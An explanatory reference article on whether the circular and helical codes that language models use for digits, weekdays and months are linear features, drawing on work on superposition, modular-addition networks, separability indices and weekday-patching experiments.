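# Are circular and helical number codes linear features or irreducible multi-dimensional ones?

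## What it means for a number code to be linear

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, short numbers) and predicts the next token. The network turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which every layer updates. The list at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. An activation is a vector, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Researchers look at where these points lie to learn how a model adds two numbers or works out which month comes four after October. They have repeatedly found that the points for numbers, weekdays and months lie in order around a circle or along a helix.

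Much of the research on the internals of language models assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, roughly the claim that a model stores each property of a text along its own straight line through activation space. Researchers have used this name for several different claims, and a circular number code contradicts some of them but is compatible with others.

### Directions, features and superposition

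A *direction* is a fixed vector in activation space. How far an activation reaches along it is one number, a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model encodes, such as "this text is in French" or "this number ends in 7". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tied the two together in the definition from which most later work starts. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and a value xᵢ, and the activation is the sum

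x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text, as long as the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and much of the dispute over circles is about what to count as a feature.

A model has many more properties to encode than it has dimensions. It can still fit them in by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many of those. This arrangement, called *superposition*, causes interference, where one active feature makes others look faintly active too. The interference stays low as long as only a few features are active at a time.

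A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, trained to predict some property. For a property with ten possible values, researchers train one weighted sum per value and predict the value with the highest sum. *Principal component analysis* (PCA), another common tool in this research, finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. Plotting the activations along two of these directions makes rings of months or digits visible. But PCA ranks directions only by how much the activations vary along them, and a direction with little variation can still affect the model's output.

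### The circle and the helix

A *number circle* with period T stores the number n as two coordinates along two perpendicular directions:

( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) )

With T = 10, each step of one turns the point by 36 degrees, and the ten digits land here:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
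| Sine | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.00 | −0.59 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.59 |

The numbers 3, 13 and 23 all fall on the same point. The circle therefore encodes only the remainder of n after division by 10 (n mod 10), not the size of n. The points for 9 and 0 are neighbours, like December and January on a circle of months.

To keep the size as well, a code needs something that grows with n. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activation for a number as a *generalized helix*, h(n) = C·B(n), where

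B(n) = ( n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/Tₖ), sin(2πn/Tₖ) )

The matrix C has one column for each entry of B(n), and each column is a direction in activation space. With a single period the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes nine entries: one line and four circles. (The circle of period 2 is hardly a circle. Its sine is zero at every whole number, which leaves one point for the even numbers and one for the odd.)

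Whether these codes are linear depends on what counts as the feature. The circle is not linear in n itself, because going from 0 to 5 moves the point two units to the left, and going from 5 to 10 moves it back. It is linear by construction in the cosine and the sine, since it is a sum of two fixed directions weighted by those values.

### One-dimensional, or additive

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a line and that a model's state is a sum of a few such representations. They reject the claim about lines because they found circles for weekdays and months in two language models, but they keep the claim about sums. They explain that the circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace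 has more than one dimension.

An early version of their paper prompted Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, to revisit the 2022 definition. In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah concedes that the definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linearity in this sense requires *composition as addition*, meaning that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and *intensity as scaling*, meaning that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature is more strongly present. Olah calls this property "much deeper" than one-dimensionality because most existing methods would need only small changes if some features had several dimensions, whereas even basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights, would be open again if features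 did not add and scale.

On this reading, a multi-dimensional feature can be linear, but scaling requires every point on it to extend into a ray from zero, along which the meaning stays fixed and only the strength changes. On the digit circle, a weak 2 would sit at (0.15, 0.48) and a strong one at (0.62, 1.90), while changing from 2 to 3 would mean turning around the centre. A probe for one value then identifies one ray. Olah therefore holds that the older evidence from probes and from adding vectors to activations still stands, because it was evidence about adding and scaling.

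Scaling causes more trouble if the cosine and the sine each count as a feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaling a cosine never gives a stronger version of the same cosine. It gives either the cosine of a different angle or a value that no cosine can have. The cosine for the digit 1 is 0.81. Half of that is the cosine of an angle between those for the digits 1 and 2, and twice that is not the cosine of any angle. The straight part of the helix has the same problem on its own, because doubling the component for 20 gives the component for 40. So if a circle is described as two features, each is one-dimensional, but scaling it changes which number it represents or gives an impossible value. A single two-dimensional feature can be scaled without this problem, but only if the model treats distance from the centre as strength.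 A plot in which all the points lie at about the same distance from the centre doesn't show whether the model does this.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that its meaning varies between them. They adopt two definitions from Lewis Smith. The strong version is "All features used by neural networks are represented by linear directions." The weak version replaces "all" with "some".

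The survey lists the weekday and month circles and the number helix as counterexamples to the strong version. Smith's wording, in the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), was softer and covered "all (or the vast majority of) features". A single circle refutes the survey's wording but not Smith's. No counterexample refutes the weak version, because anyone can reply that it was not one of the features meant.

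The same table lists a code that looks less linear than any circle. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network, encoded a token's position in concentric layers. Distance from the centre determines the position, so making an activation longer changes which position it represents. This code therefore fails Olah's scaling condition, which a circular code can satisfy.

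Lee and colleagues propose testing specific claims that evidence could refute, instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. Such a claim has to name one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. It also has to state whether it concerns the formation of a representation (a linear function can recover the feature) or its use (the model's output depends on the representation).

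### Storing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that recovering features with a linear function requires more than storing them linearly. In the paper, *linear representation* means that the activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, as in the 2022 definition. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives that feature's value, up to a small error.

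The vector that reads a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" form an acute angle. A cat probe still works perfectly if it is perpendicular to the happy direction, because the happy part of the sum then adds nothing to the reading. Each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other features.

Reading every feature with a linear probe requires many dimensions. Suppose a model has m possible features, at most k of which are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that if every feature must be readable by a linear probe, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k², and that a constant multiple of k²·log m is enough. Doubling k then roughly quadruples the number of dimensions required, instead of about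 doubling it. A layer can therefore store features linearly and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to read them all.

A number code can have periodic structure that a linear probe cannot read. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network whose number embeddings, the vectors it assigns to number tokens, have a strong component of period 10, yet a linear probe predicts n mod 10 from them no better than chance. Linear probes can also read features well from a representation that is not a sum of parts, as *Beyond Decodability* reports for some vision models.

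The choice of features matters even more in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), which also writes the activation as a sum of features, few of them active at once, but doesn't allow negative feature values. The cosine of the digit 5 is −1, so the cosine cannot be a single feature in this scheme. Reaching every point of a plane with non-negative weights takes at least three directions, so even a plain circle needs three or more features.

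### Three answers, and what could decide between them

Researchers looking at much the same rings have given three different answers.

1. The code violates the hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the hypothesis in its strongest form, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) treats curved codes such as the month circle as non-linear structure that linear methods miss.
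2. The code is a linear feature of more than one dimension. This is the position of Engels and colleagues, and Olah's conditions leave room for it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also find the day and month circles compatible with linearity: the feature is a plane where others are a line, and an invertible linear map sends planes to planes just as it sends lines to lines.
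3. The code is a group of one-dimensional features. Prieto and colleagues show that twelve separate features, one per month word, can settle into a ring because neighbouring months tend to turn up in the same texts. For circles in networks trained on modular arithmetic they give a different account, with the cosine and the sine as two features that each hold a value.

Part of the disagreement is only about words. The first answer depends on the one-dimensional reading of the hypothesis, so someone who holds the additive reading can accept every measurement behind it and still call the code linear. The other two answers differ in substance, because they give different accounts of what the parts are.

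We can't settle by algebra alone whether a circle is one feature or several. Any set of points in a plane, whether a ring, a square or a random scatter, can be written as a sum along two directions by adding each point's horizontal and vertical components. Engels and colleagues note in discussing their own proposal that multi-dimensional features can always be written as sums of lower-dimensional ones. The choice of directions is also arbitrary. If we turn both axes by 20 degrees, the same ten digits are still sums along two perpendicular directions, with different coordinates. To show that a circle really consists of one feature, two or twelve, we need some further fact about the data or the model. We can look for such facts by asking three questions.

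A linear function might read the cosine, the remainder, the size of the number, or the answer to a sum from a code. It may be able to read one of these but not another, so calling a code "linearly readable" means little without naming the quantity.

Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. In their example, latitude and longitude could form a two-dimensional feature that splits into two independent ones. The coordinates of the digit circle are not independent, because a cosine of 0.81 leaves only the digits 1 and 9, and so only two possible values for the sine.

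A probe cannot show whether the model computes with the shape, because an activation may contain information that no later layer uses. The usual test is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "23 + 5" and saves the activation at the first number, then runs it on "71 + 5" with the saved activation in place of the new one. If the output moves towards 28, the later layers depend on something in that activation. The activation contains much besides the circle, so to test the circle itself, the researcher replaces only the part that lies in the circle's plane, or puts in a point computed from the formula, and checks whether the answer still changes to match.

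## Addition on a circle in small transformers, and which readouts are linear

The best understood number circles come from small networks trained only on arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They then worked out from the weights how the network computes the answer, so we can check which steps are linear.

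The network reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. An attention layer moves information from the two numbers to the equals sign, a layer of 512 neurons transforms it, and an output matrix gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a *logit*. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of all pairs. It memorised these pairs first and started getting unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as *grokking*.

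### From two numbers to the answer circle

The trained network first places each number on five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round this circle k times, so its period is 113/k.

The attention layer and the neurons then combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b:

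cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On the ten-digit circle, 3 + 4 gives a cosine of (−0.31)(−0.81) − (0.95)(0.59) = −0.31 and a sine of (0.95)(−0.81) + (−0.31)(0.59) = −0.95, which is the point for 7. Attention can do some of this multiplication because it copies a vector from each number and multiplies it by a weight that also depends on the numbers. In two of the network's four attention heads, the vector and the weight vary as waves of the same frequency.

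The output matrix then scores each candidate answer c by how close its angle is to that of a + b:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, which the network stores in its output weights. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the two coordinates of the answer circle, as in a linear probe. The network sums these scores over its five frequencies.

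No linear function can do the middle step, because a linear function of the two embeddings always has the form f(a) + g(b). If we hold a fixed and let b run through all 113 values, a + b passes through every remainder once, so cos(w(a+b)) averages to zero. The same happens with b fixed. The cosine is therefore uncorrelated with any function of a alone or b alone, and the best linear prediction of it is a constant. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the effect in a network trained to add modulo 23, whose ReLU neurons replace negative inputs with zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced the ReLU with squaring after training, but fell to 4.1%, about the level of guessing, when they replaced it with a linear function.

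The last step is linear in practice as well as in theory. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from neurons to scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Keeping only the part of the neuron activations along these directions halved the network's error on unseen pairs (its *loss*). Removing that part raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. The two tests show that the output depends almost entirely on these directions, which a successful probe would not show. Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed the same procedure for pretrained language models.

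### Why one circle is rarely enough

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbour on the circle scores cos(2π/113), so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. The network would have to multiply its scores by about 650 to make the right answer 2.7 times as probable as that neighbour. Any other frequency gives the same margin because 113 is prime, so every frequency produces the same 113 evenly spaced points in a different order.

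A second circle is useful because it orders the numbers differently. The circle of frequency 14 has a period of about 8.07, so an answer that is off by 8 gets almost as high a score as the correct one. On the circle of frequency 35, the same wrong answer lies nearly opposite the correct one. The table gives the scores for two such errors, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

| Answer is off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
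|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The wrong answer with the highest sum is now off by 16, so the margin has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a modulus n, randomly chosen frequencies give a good margin if their number is proportional to log n. They rarely found networks that use a single frequency, and those were at the edge of the training settings they tried.

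### The pizza algorithm

A network can represent its inputs on a circle without adding angles in the way just described. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call that procedure the *clock* and describe a second one, the *pizza*, which they found in transformers whose attention they held constant. A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

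On the ten-digit circle, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is (−0.56, 0.77), at an angle of 126 degrees, which is half the angle of 7. The digits 8 and 9 also have a sum ending in 7, but their midpoint is (0.56, −0.77), exactly opposite. A weighted sum that is high for one midpoint is equally low for the other, so linear scores cannot pick 7 for both pairs. Absolute values can, because they treat opposite points alike. ReLU neurons compute them easily, and the difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the angle. The resulting score for c is

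|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, and it shrinks to zero when they lie opposite each other. The pairs 1 + 6 and 2 + 7 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers differ. Zhong and colleagues worked with modulus 59, where no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Their pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three. For one circle on its own, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75.4%.

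Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. They downloaded the clock model that Zhong and colleagues published and examined its neurons' inputs one frequency at a time. The points filled a disc, as averaging predicts, whereas a clock should produce only the rim. They found the same disc across hundreds of networks, and argue that the pure clock doesn't occur in practice. But the two kinds of network seem to differ in their scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score still varies once a − b is fixed, relative to its overall variation, and got 0.85 for their clock and 0.17 for their pizza. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), trained modulo 31, all measure between 0.976 and 0.990, much closer to the clock than to the pizza.

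This dispute has limited bearing on the linear representation hypothesis because it concerns how the network computes the answer circle. Both accounts require a nonlinear step to get there, and both end with the same linear scores. The pizza algorithm does bear on Olah's scaling condition. Its extra factor moves the answer point towards or away from the centre, which scales all the scores together and leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. Distance from the centre therefore acts as strength here, while the angle encodes the answer.

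### Reading ten digits from one circle

The circle has only ten digits, so we can check by hand which quantities a linear function can read from it. The cosine and sine are easy to check because each lies along its own direction.

The scores used to pick out a digit are also linear, and only the final step of choosing the highest of the ten is not. To score the digit 7, we weight the coordinates by the cosine and sine of its angle, −0.31 and −0.95. In the second row of the table below, 7 scores 1.00 and no other digit scores more than 0.81, so a threshold of 0.9 separates 7 from the rest. A line can separate each digit from the others in this way because the digits are the corners of a regular decagon.

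| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "is it 7?" | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Best linear estimate of the digit | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Period-2 component | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

However, no weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, gives the numerical value n for every digit. At the midpoint of two points, such a function takes the average of its values at those points. The points for 0 and 5 have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so the function would have to equal 2.5 there. But 1 and 6 have the same midpoint, which requires 3.5. The best linear fit, 4.5 − cos − 3.08·sin, explains 63% of the variance, but it gives 0 and 4 the same value, and likewise 5 and 9.

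To recover the number exactly, we need the angle, which we get from an arctangent. For the point (−0.31, −0.95), the ratio of sine to cosine is about 3.08, whose arctangent is 72 degrees. Both coordinates are negative, so the point is on the opposite side of the circle, at 252 degrees, and the digit is 252/36 = 7 rather than 72/36 = 2. A regression probe can therefore fail to predict n from a circle even when the digit is present and a linear classifier could find it.

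Odd and even digits alternate around the circle, so no straight line separates them. The five even digits form a regular pentagon around the centre, and so do the five odd ones. Any linear function therefore has the same average over both groups, so it cannot be higher for every even digit than for every odd one. Parity is instead a nonlinear function of position on the circle. If x is the cosine of a digit's angle, 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. A code that also has a period-2 component, like the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, has these same values along a single direction, so a threshold at zero separates even from odd.

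Adding more periods makes more of these readouts linear. With periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, the ten digits take up nine dimensions, and every function of the digit, including its parity and its value, is linear in the coordinates. Whether a property can be read linearly therefore depends on which circles are present as well as the shape of each one.

### Two dimensions, ten, or P − 1

The same count holds for any modulus P. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that the functions of a + b that average to zero span P − 1 dimensions, whether we build them from waves of every frequency or from one indicator per answer. So a network that used every frequency would have the same space available as one with a separate feature for each answer.

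*Neural collapse*, a standard theory of classifiers, predicts that a network trained long enough on K equally common classes arranges its class vectors in K − 1 dimensions, all equally far apart. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. The theory predicts 96 dimensions for this task, but they found two, with both the embeddings and the output weights forming a circle.

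They explain this as a trade-off. Spreading the classes over 96 dimensions separates them better than a circle does, but it requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. In their worked example, the circle's loss is higher by 0.236, but its weight penalty before scaling is 13.9, compared with 96.5 for the 96-dimensional arrangement, so a penalty coefficient of only about 0.003 is enough to favour the circle. I would not rely heavily on that threshold.

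At the scale of scores used in the example, both arrangements give the correct answer a probability below 3%, far lower than a well-trained network gives it. The comparison also leaves out arrangements of several circles, like those Nanda and colleagues found.

Across the published networks, two dimensions is the low extreme:

- The network of Nanda and colleagues uses ten dimensions where neural collapse predicts 112. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, use three or four frequencies each, so six or eight dimensions.
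- The network of He and colleagues uses all 11 frequencies available modulo 23, which makes 22 dimensions, exactly P − 1. They trained it on every pair, with none held out. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread over frequencies under that kind of training.
- Some networks have no circles at all. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained in their main experiments had circular embeddings, and the others included lines and more complicated curves.

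These networks also provide evidence about whether a circle is one feature or two. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron responds to a single frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency have their peaks spread evenly around the circle. No pair of axes is special, so the plane looks like a more natural unit than the separate cosine and sine features that Prieto and colleagues describe for such circles.

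The network studied by Nanda and colleagues mostly handles circles of different frequencies separately, with a single frequency accounting for most of the variation in 433 of its 512 neurons. But the circles are not statistically independent. With a prime modulus, a point on one circle determines the number, which determines the point on every other circle. A test that splits a code only where its parts are independent would therefore treat all five circles as one feature, even though the network mostly computes with them separately.

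## Weekday and month circles, and the test for irreducible features

Networks trained only on modular addition develop circles because circles solve that task. Language models are trained to predict ordinary text, yet Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 small and in the more capable Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They wanted to know whether such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature or several simpler features that share a plane. To find out, they defined statistically when a feature can be split into simpler ones, then changed the weekday or month inside the models to see whether their answers changed to match.

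### When a feature splits into parts

In their definition, a d-dimensional feature is a function f that assigns d numbers to some inputs. The feature is active on those inputs and inactive on all others. Over a large body of text, its values form a set of points in d dimensions, and the definition concerns only how those points are distributed.

To test whether the feature splits, we rotate the cloud with a matrix R, shift it by a constant c, and divide the resulting coordinates into two groups, a and b:

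R·f + c = (a, b)

The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the cloud is *separable*:

p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b)

Knowing a then gives no information about b. Every Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud is separable, however stretched or tilted, because we can turn the axes to line up with it. The second condition is that the cloud is a *mixture*:

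p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

The symbol δ(b) fixes b at exactly zero, so a share w of the points lies in a space of fewer dimensions (a line, if the full space is a plane) and the rest lie elsewhere. Engels and colleagues give the example of dog breeds, each stored along its own direction. A text about a poodle has a nonzero value along the poodle direction and zero along all the others.

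A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift meets either condition. With this definition they rewrite the superposition hypothesis of 2022 as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now an irreducible feature with one or a few dimensions, and the columns of each matrix Vᵢ span that feature's own small subspace. These subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. The paper also proves that a space still has room for exponentially many such features, although the guaranteed number falls as the features get more dimensions.

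### A square splits, a heptagon does not

Regular polygons are good test cases because seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle form a heptagon and twelve months form a dodecagon. The polygon calculations below are original to this reference.

A full circle with points spread evenly around it is not separable. Its coordinates x = cos θ and y = sin θ are uncorrelated, because xy averages to zero. But independence would also require

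E[x²y²] = E[x²]·E[y²] = 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4

Since xy is half of sin 2θ, the true value of E[x²y²] is 1/8. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because points spread evenly around a circle look the same from every angle.

With four points, however, a ring can be exactly two independent binary features, even though a plot of it shows a perfect cycle. If the four seasons are equally common and sit at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, turning the plane by 45 degrees moves them to the corners (±0.71, ±0.71), and all four combinations of signs are equally likely. One coordinate then separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, and the other separates spring and summer from autumn and winter.

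No other regular polygon splits in this way. If the coordinates x and y are independent, every value of x occurs with every value of y, so the points form a rectangular grid. A straight line meets a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle has at most two columns and two rows, or four points. The seven weekdays and the twelve months therefore can't form such a grid, however often each word occurs.

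The mixture condition is more awkward because, read literally, it classifies seven exact points as a mixture. Any two points lie on a line, so we can turn and shift the plane until the line through Monday and Tuesday becomes the axis b = 0. Those two days then have b exactly zero and the other five do not, which meets the condition with w = 2/7. The same argument applies to any finite set of points in a plane. A continuous circle does not meet the condition, because a line crosses it in at most two points, and two points out of infinitely many have probability zero.

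The explanation in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. It requires an irreducible feature to be spread throughout its space, with no region where the probability is concentrated, but a perfect heptagon has all its probability on seven points. Real activations scatter a little around each day, so no three of them need lie on one line. Every perfect heptagon would therefore fail the exact condition, and almost any noisy one would pass. The condition is of little use for weekdays, and we need to measure how reducible the feature is instead.

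### Two indices

Engels and colleagues do replace both conditions with degrees. The *separability index* is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information one group of coordinates gives about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A value of zero means the feature splits into independent parts, so a high value is evidence that the feature is irreducible.

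The *ε-mixture index* is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

In a plane, each direction v and offset c define a line, and the index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around any one line. With ε = 0.1, the band extends from the line by a tenth of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from it. A high index is evidence against an irreducible feature. The reading notes *Notes on Geometry Papers* give an example in which 60% of the points use one direction and 40% use a perpendicular one. The band around the line along the first direction contains 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.6.

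The researchers estimate both indices in two dimensions only. For S, they centre the cloud, scale it to a standard size, and lay a 40-by-40 grid over it. They count the points in each cell, compute the mutual information from the counts, and repeat this for 1,000 angles. For M, they start with a soft-edged band and move it by gradient descent for 10,000 steps, sharpening its edges as they go.

This table uses ideal polygons as a guide to what values to expect. All the points on a circle are equally common, and S is calculated from the exact points instead of grid cells.

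| Points on the circle | S in bits (higher = harder to split) | M at ε = 0.1 (lower = less of a mixture) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 4 (seasons) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 (weekdays) | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| 10 (digits) | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| 12 (months) | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Continuous circle | no finite value | 0.22 |

Because a line can be drawn through any two points, M is at least 2/7 for weekdays and 2/12 for months. For months, a band near the edge of the circle also includes a third neighbouring point, which raises M to 3/12. Even a continuous circle has an M of 0.22, because such a band covers a whole arc. Whether the circle is seven points or continuous decides the result under the literal condition, but it changes M by only 0.07.

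### Three rings among a thousand clusters

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They clustered similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each cluster reconstructs. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, three of the 1,000 clusters showed rings, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.

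The weekday cluster has a separability index S of 0.95 bits and a mixture index M of 0.475 in the plane where its ring is clearest. An ideal heptagon has S = 1.95 bits and M = 0.29, so by both measures the real cluster is considerably easier to split than seven equal points. This may be partly because the days are not equally common in text and the points lie at different distances from the centre. The case for irreducibility depends on a comparison with the other clusters. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 clusters have S below 0.2 and M above 0.4, so the weekday cluster stands out much more by S than by M.

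Engels and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 clusters by S·(1 − M), averaging each index over several planes. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A second way of combining the indices put weekdays 8th and years 12th, but months only 105th. The researchers had already picked out the three rings by eye after looking at about half the clusters. The ranks therefore show that the indices broadly agree with human judgment, but not that a high score identifies a ring. Eight clusters scored higher than weekdays on the main ranking, and the researchers are unsure whether they simply failed to interpret some of the high scorers.

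The weekday and month rings are clearest in the second and third principal components of their clusters, and the ring of years in the third and fourth. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active, and the ring widens as this strength increases, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Olah's scaling condition requires this shape, but I would treat it as weak support, because a sparse autoencoder builds every reconstruction from non-negative multiples of fixed directions, and the multiples of even one direction form a ray.

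### Calendar arithmetic

None of this shows that a model uses its circles. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for tasks that might need them, and wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday prompts (seven weekdays, each with one to seven days added) and 144 month prompts (twelve months, each with one to twelve months added). They counted an answer as right if the correct day or month scored higher than every other day or month.

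| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the weekday and month circles but does no better than guessing at weekday and month arithmetic. A model can therefore arrange the months in a ring without being able to count along it, and success at this arithmetic can't be what makes the ring form in GPT-2. Prieto and colleagues trace month rings to which words appear together in text, an explanation that would also apply to a model that can't count months.

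The two larger models fail in different ways. Seventeen of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months were one month too early, as we might expect if its code makes neighbouring months easy to confuse or if it miscounts by one. Eighteen of Llama's 20 wrong answers about weekdays were Tuesday or Thursday, almost regardless of the question. Both models also did very badly when Engels and colleagues posed the same sums as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, so whatever method they use for calendar words does not carry over to that notation.

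### Changing the day inside the model

The main experiment replaces the day on the circle and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is", and the researchers want the model to answer as if it had read "Thursday" instead of "Monday".

1. They collect the activations at the weekday token over all 49 prompts, at one layer, and keep the five directions along which these vary most.
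2. They fit a linear probe that turns the five coordinates into the day's point on a circle, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They call it a *circular probe*.
3. They construct a new activation that has Thursday's point in the circle's plane and the average over all prompts everywhere else.
4. They let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output has moved from Wednesday towards Saturday.

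In symbols, with x̄ for the average activation, W for the five directions, P for the probe and P⁺ for its pseudoinverse (the closest thing it has to an inverse), the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(α′) − P·W·x̄ )

(The paper prints the last term as x̄ alone, which has too many dimensions to subtract from a point in a plane.) Thursday's point comes from the formula for the circle, not from a run of the model on a Thursday prompt, so this is a more specific test than ordinary activation patching.

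The researchers tried every replacement day and month at every layer, 294 cases for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score and averaged the difference over all cases. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average for weekdays was −2.58, so the new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the original. In the early layers of both models, writing a point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a run on the other day. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It disappeared in later layers because the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt around layers 15 to 17, after which a change at the weekday token comes too late to affect the answer.

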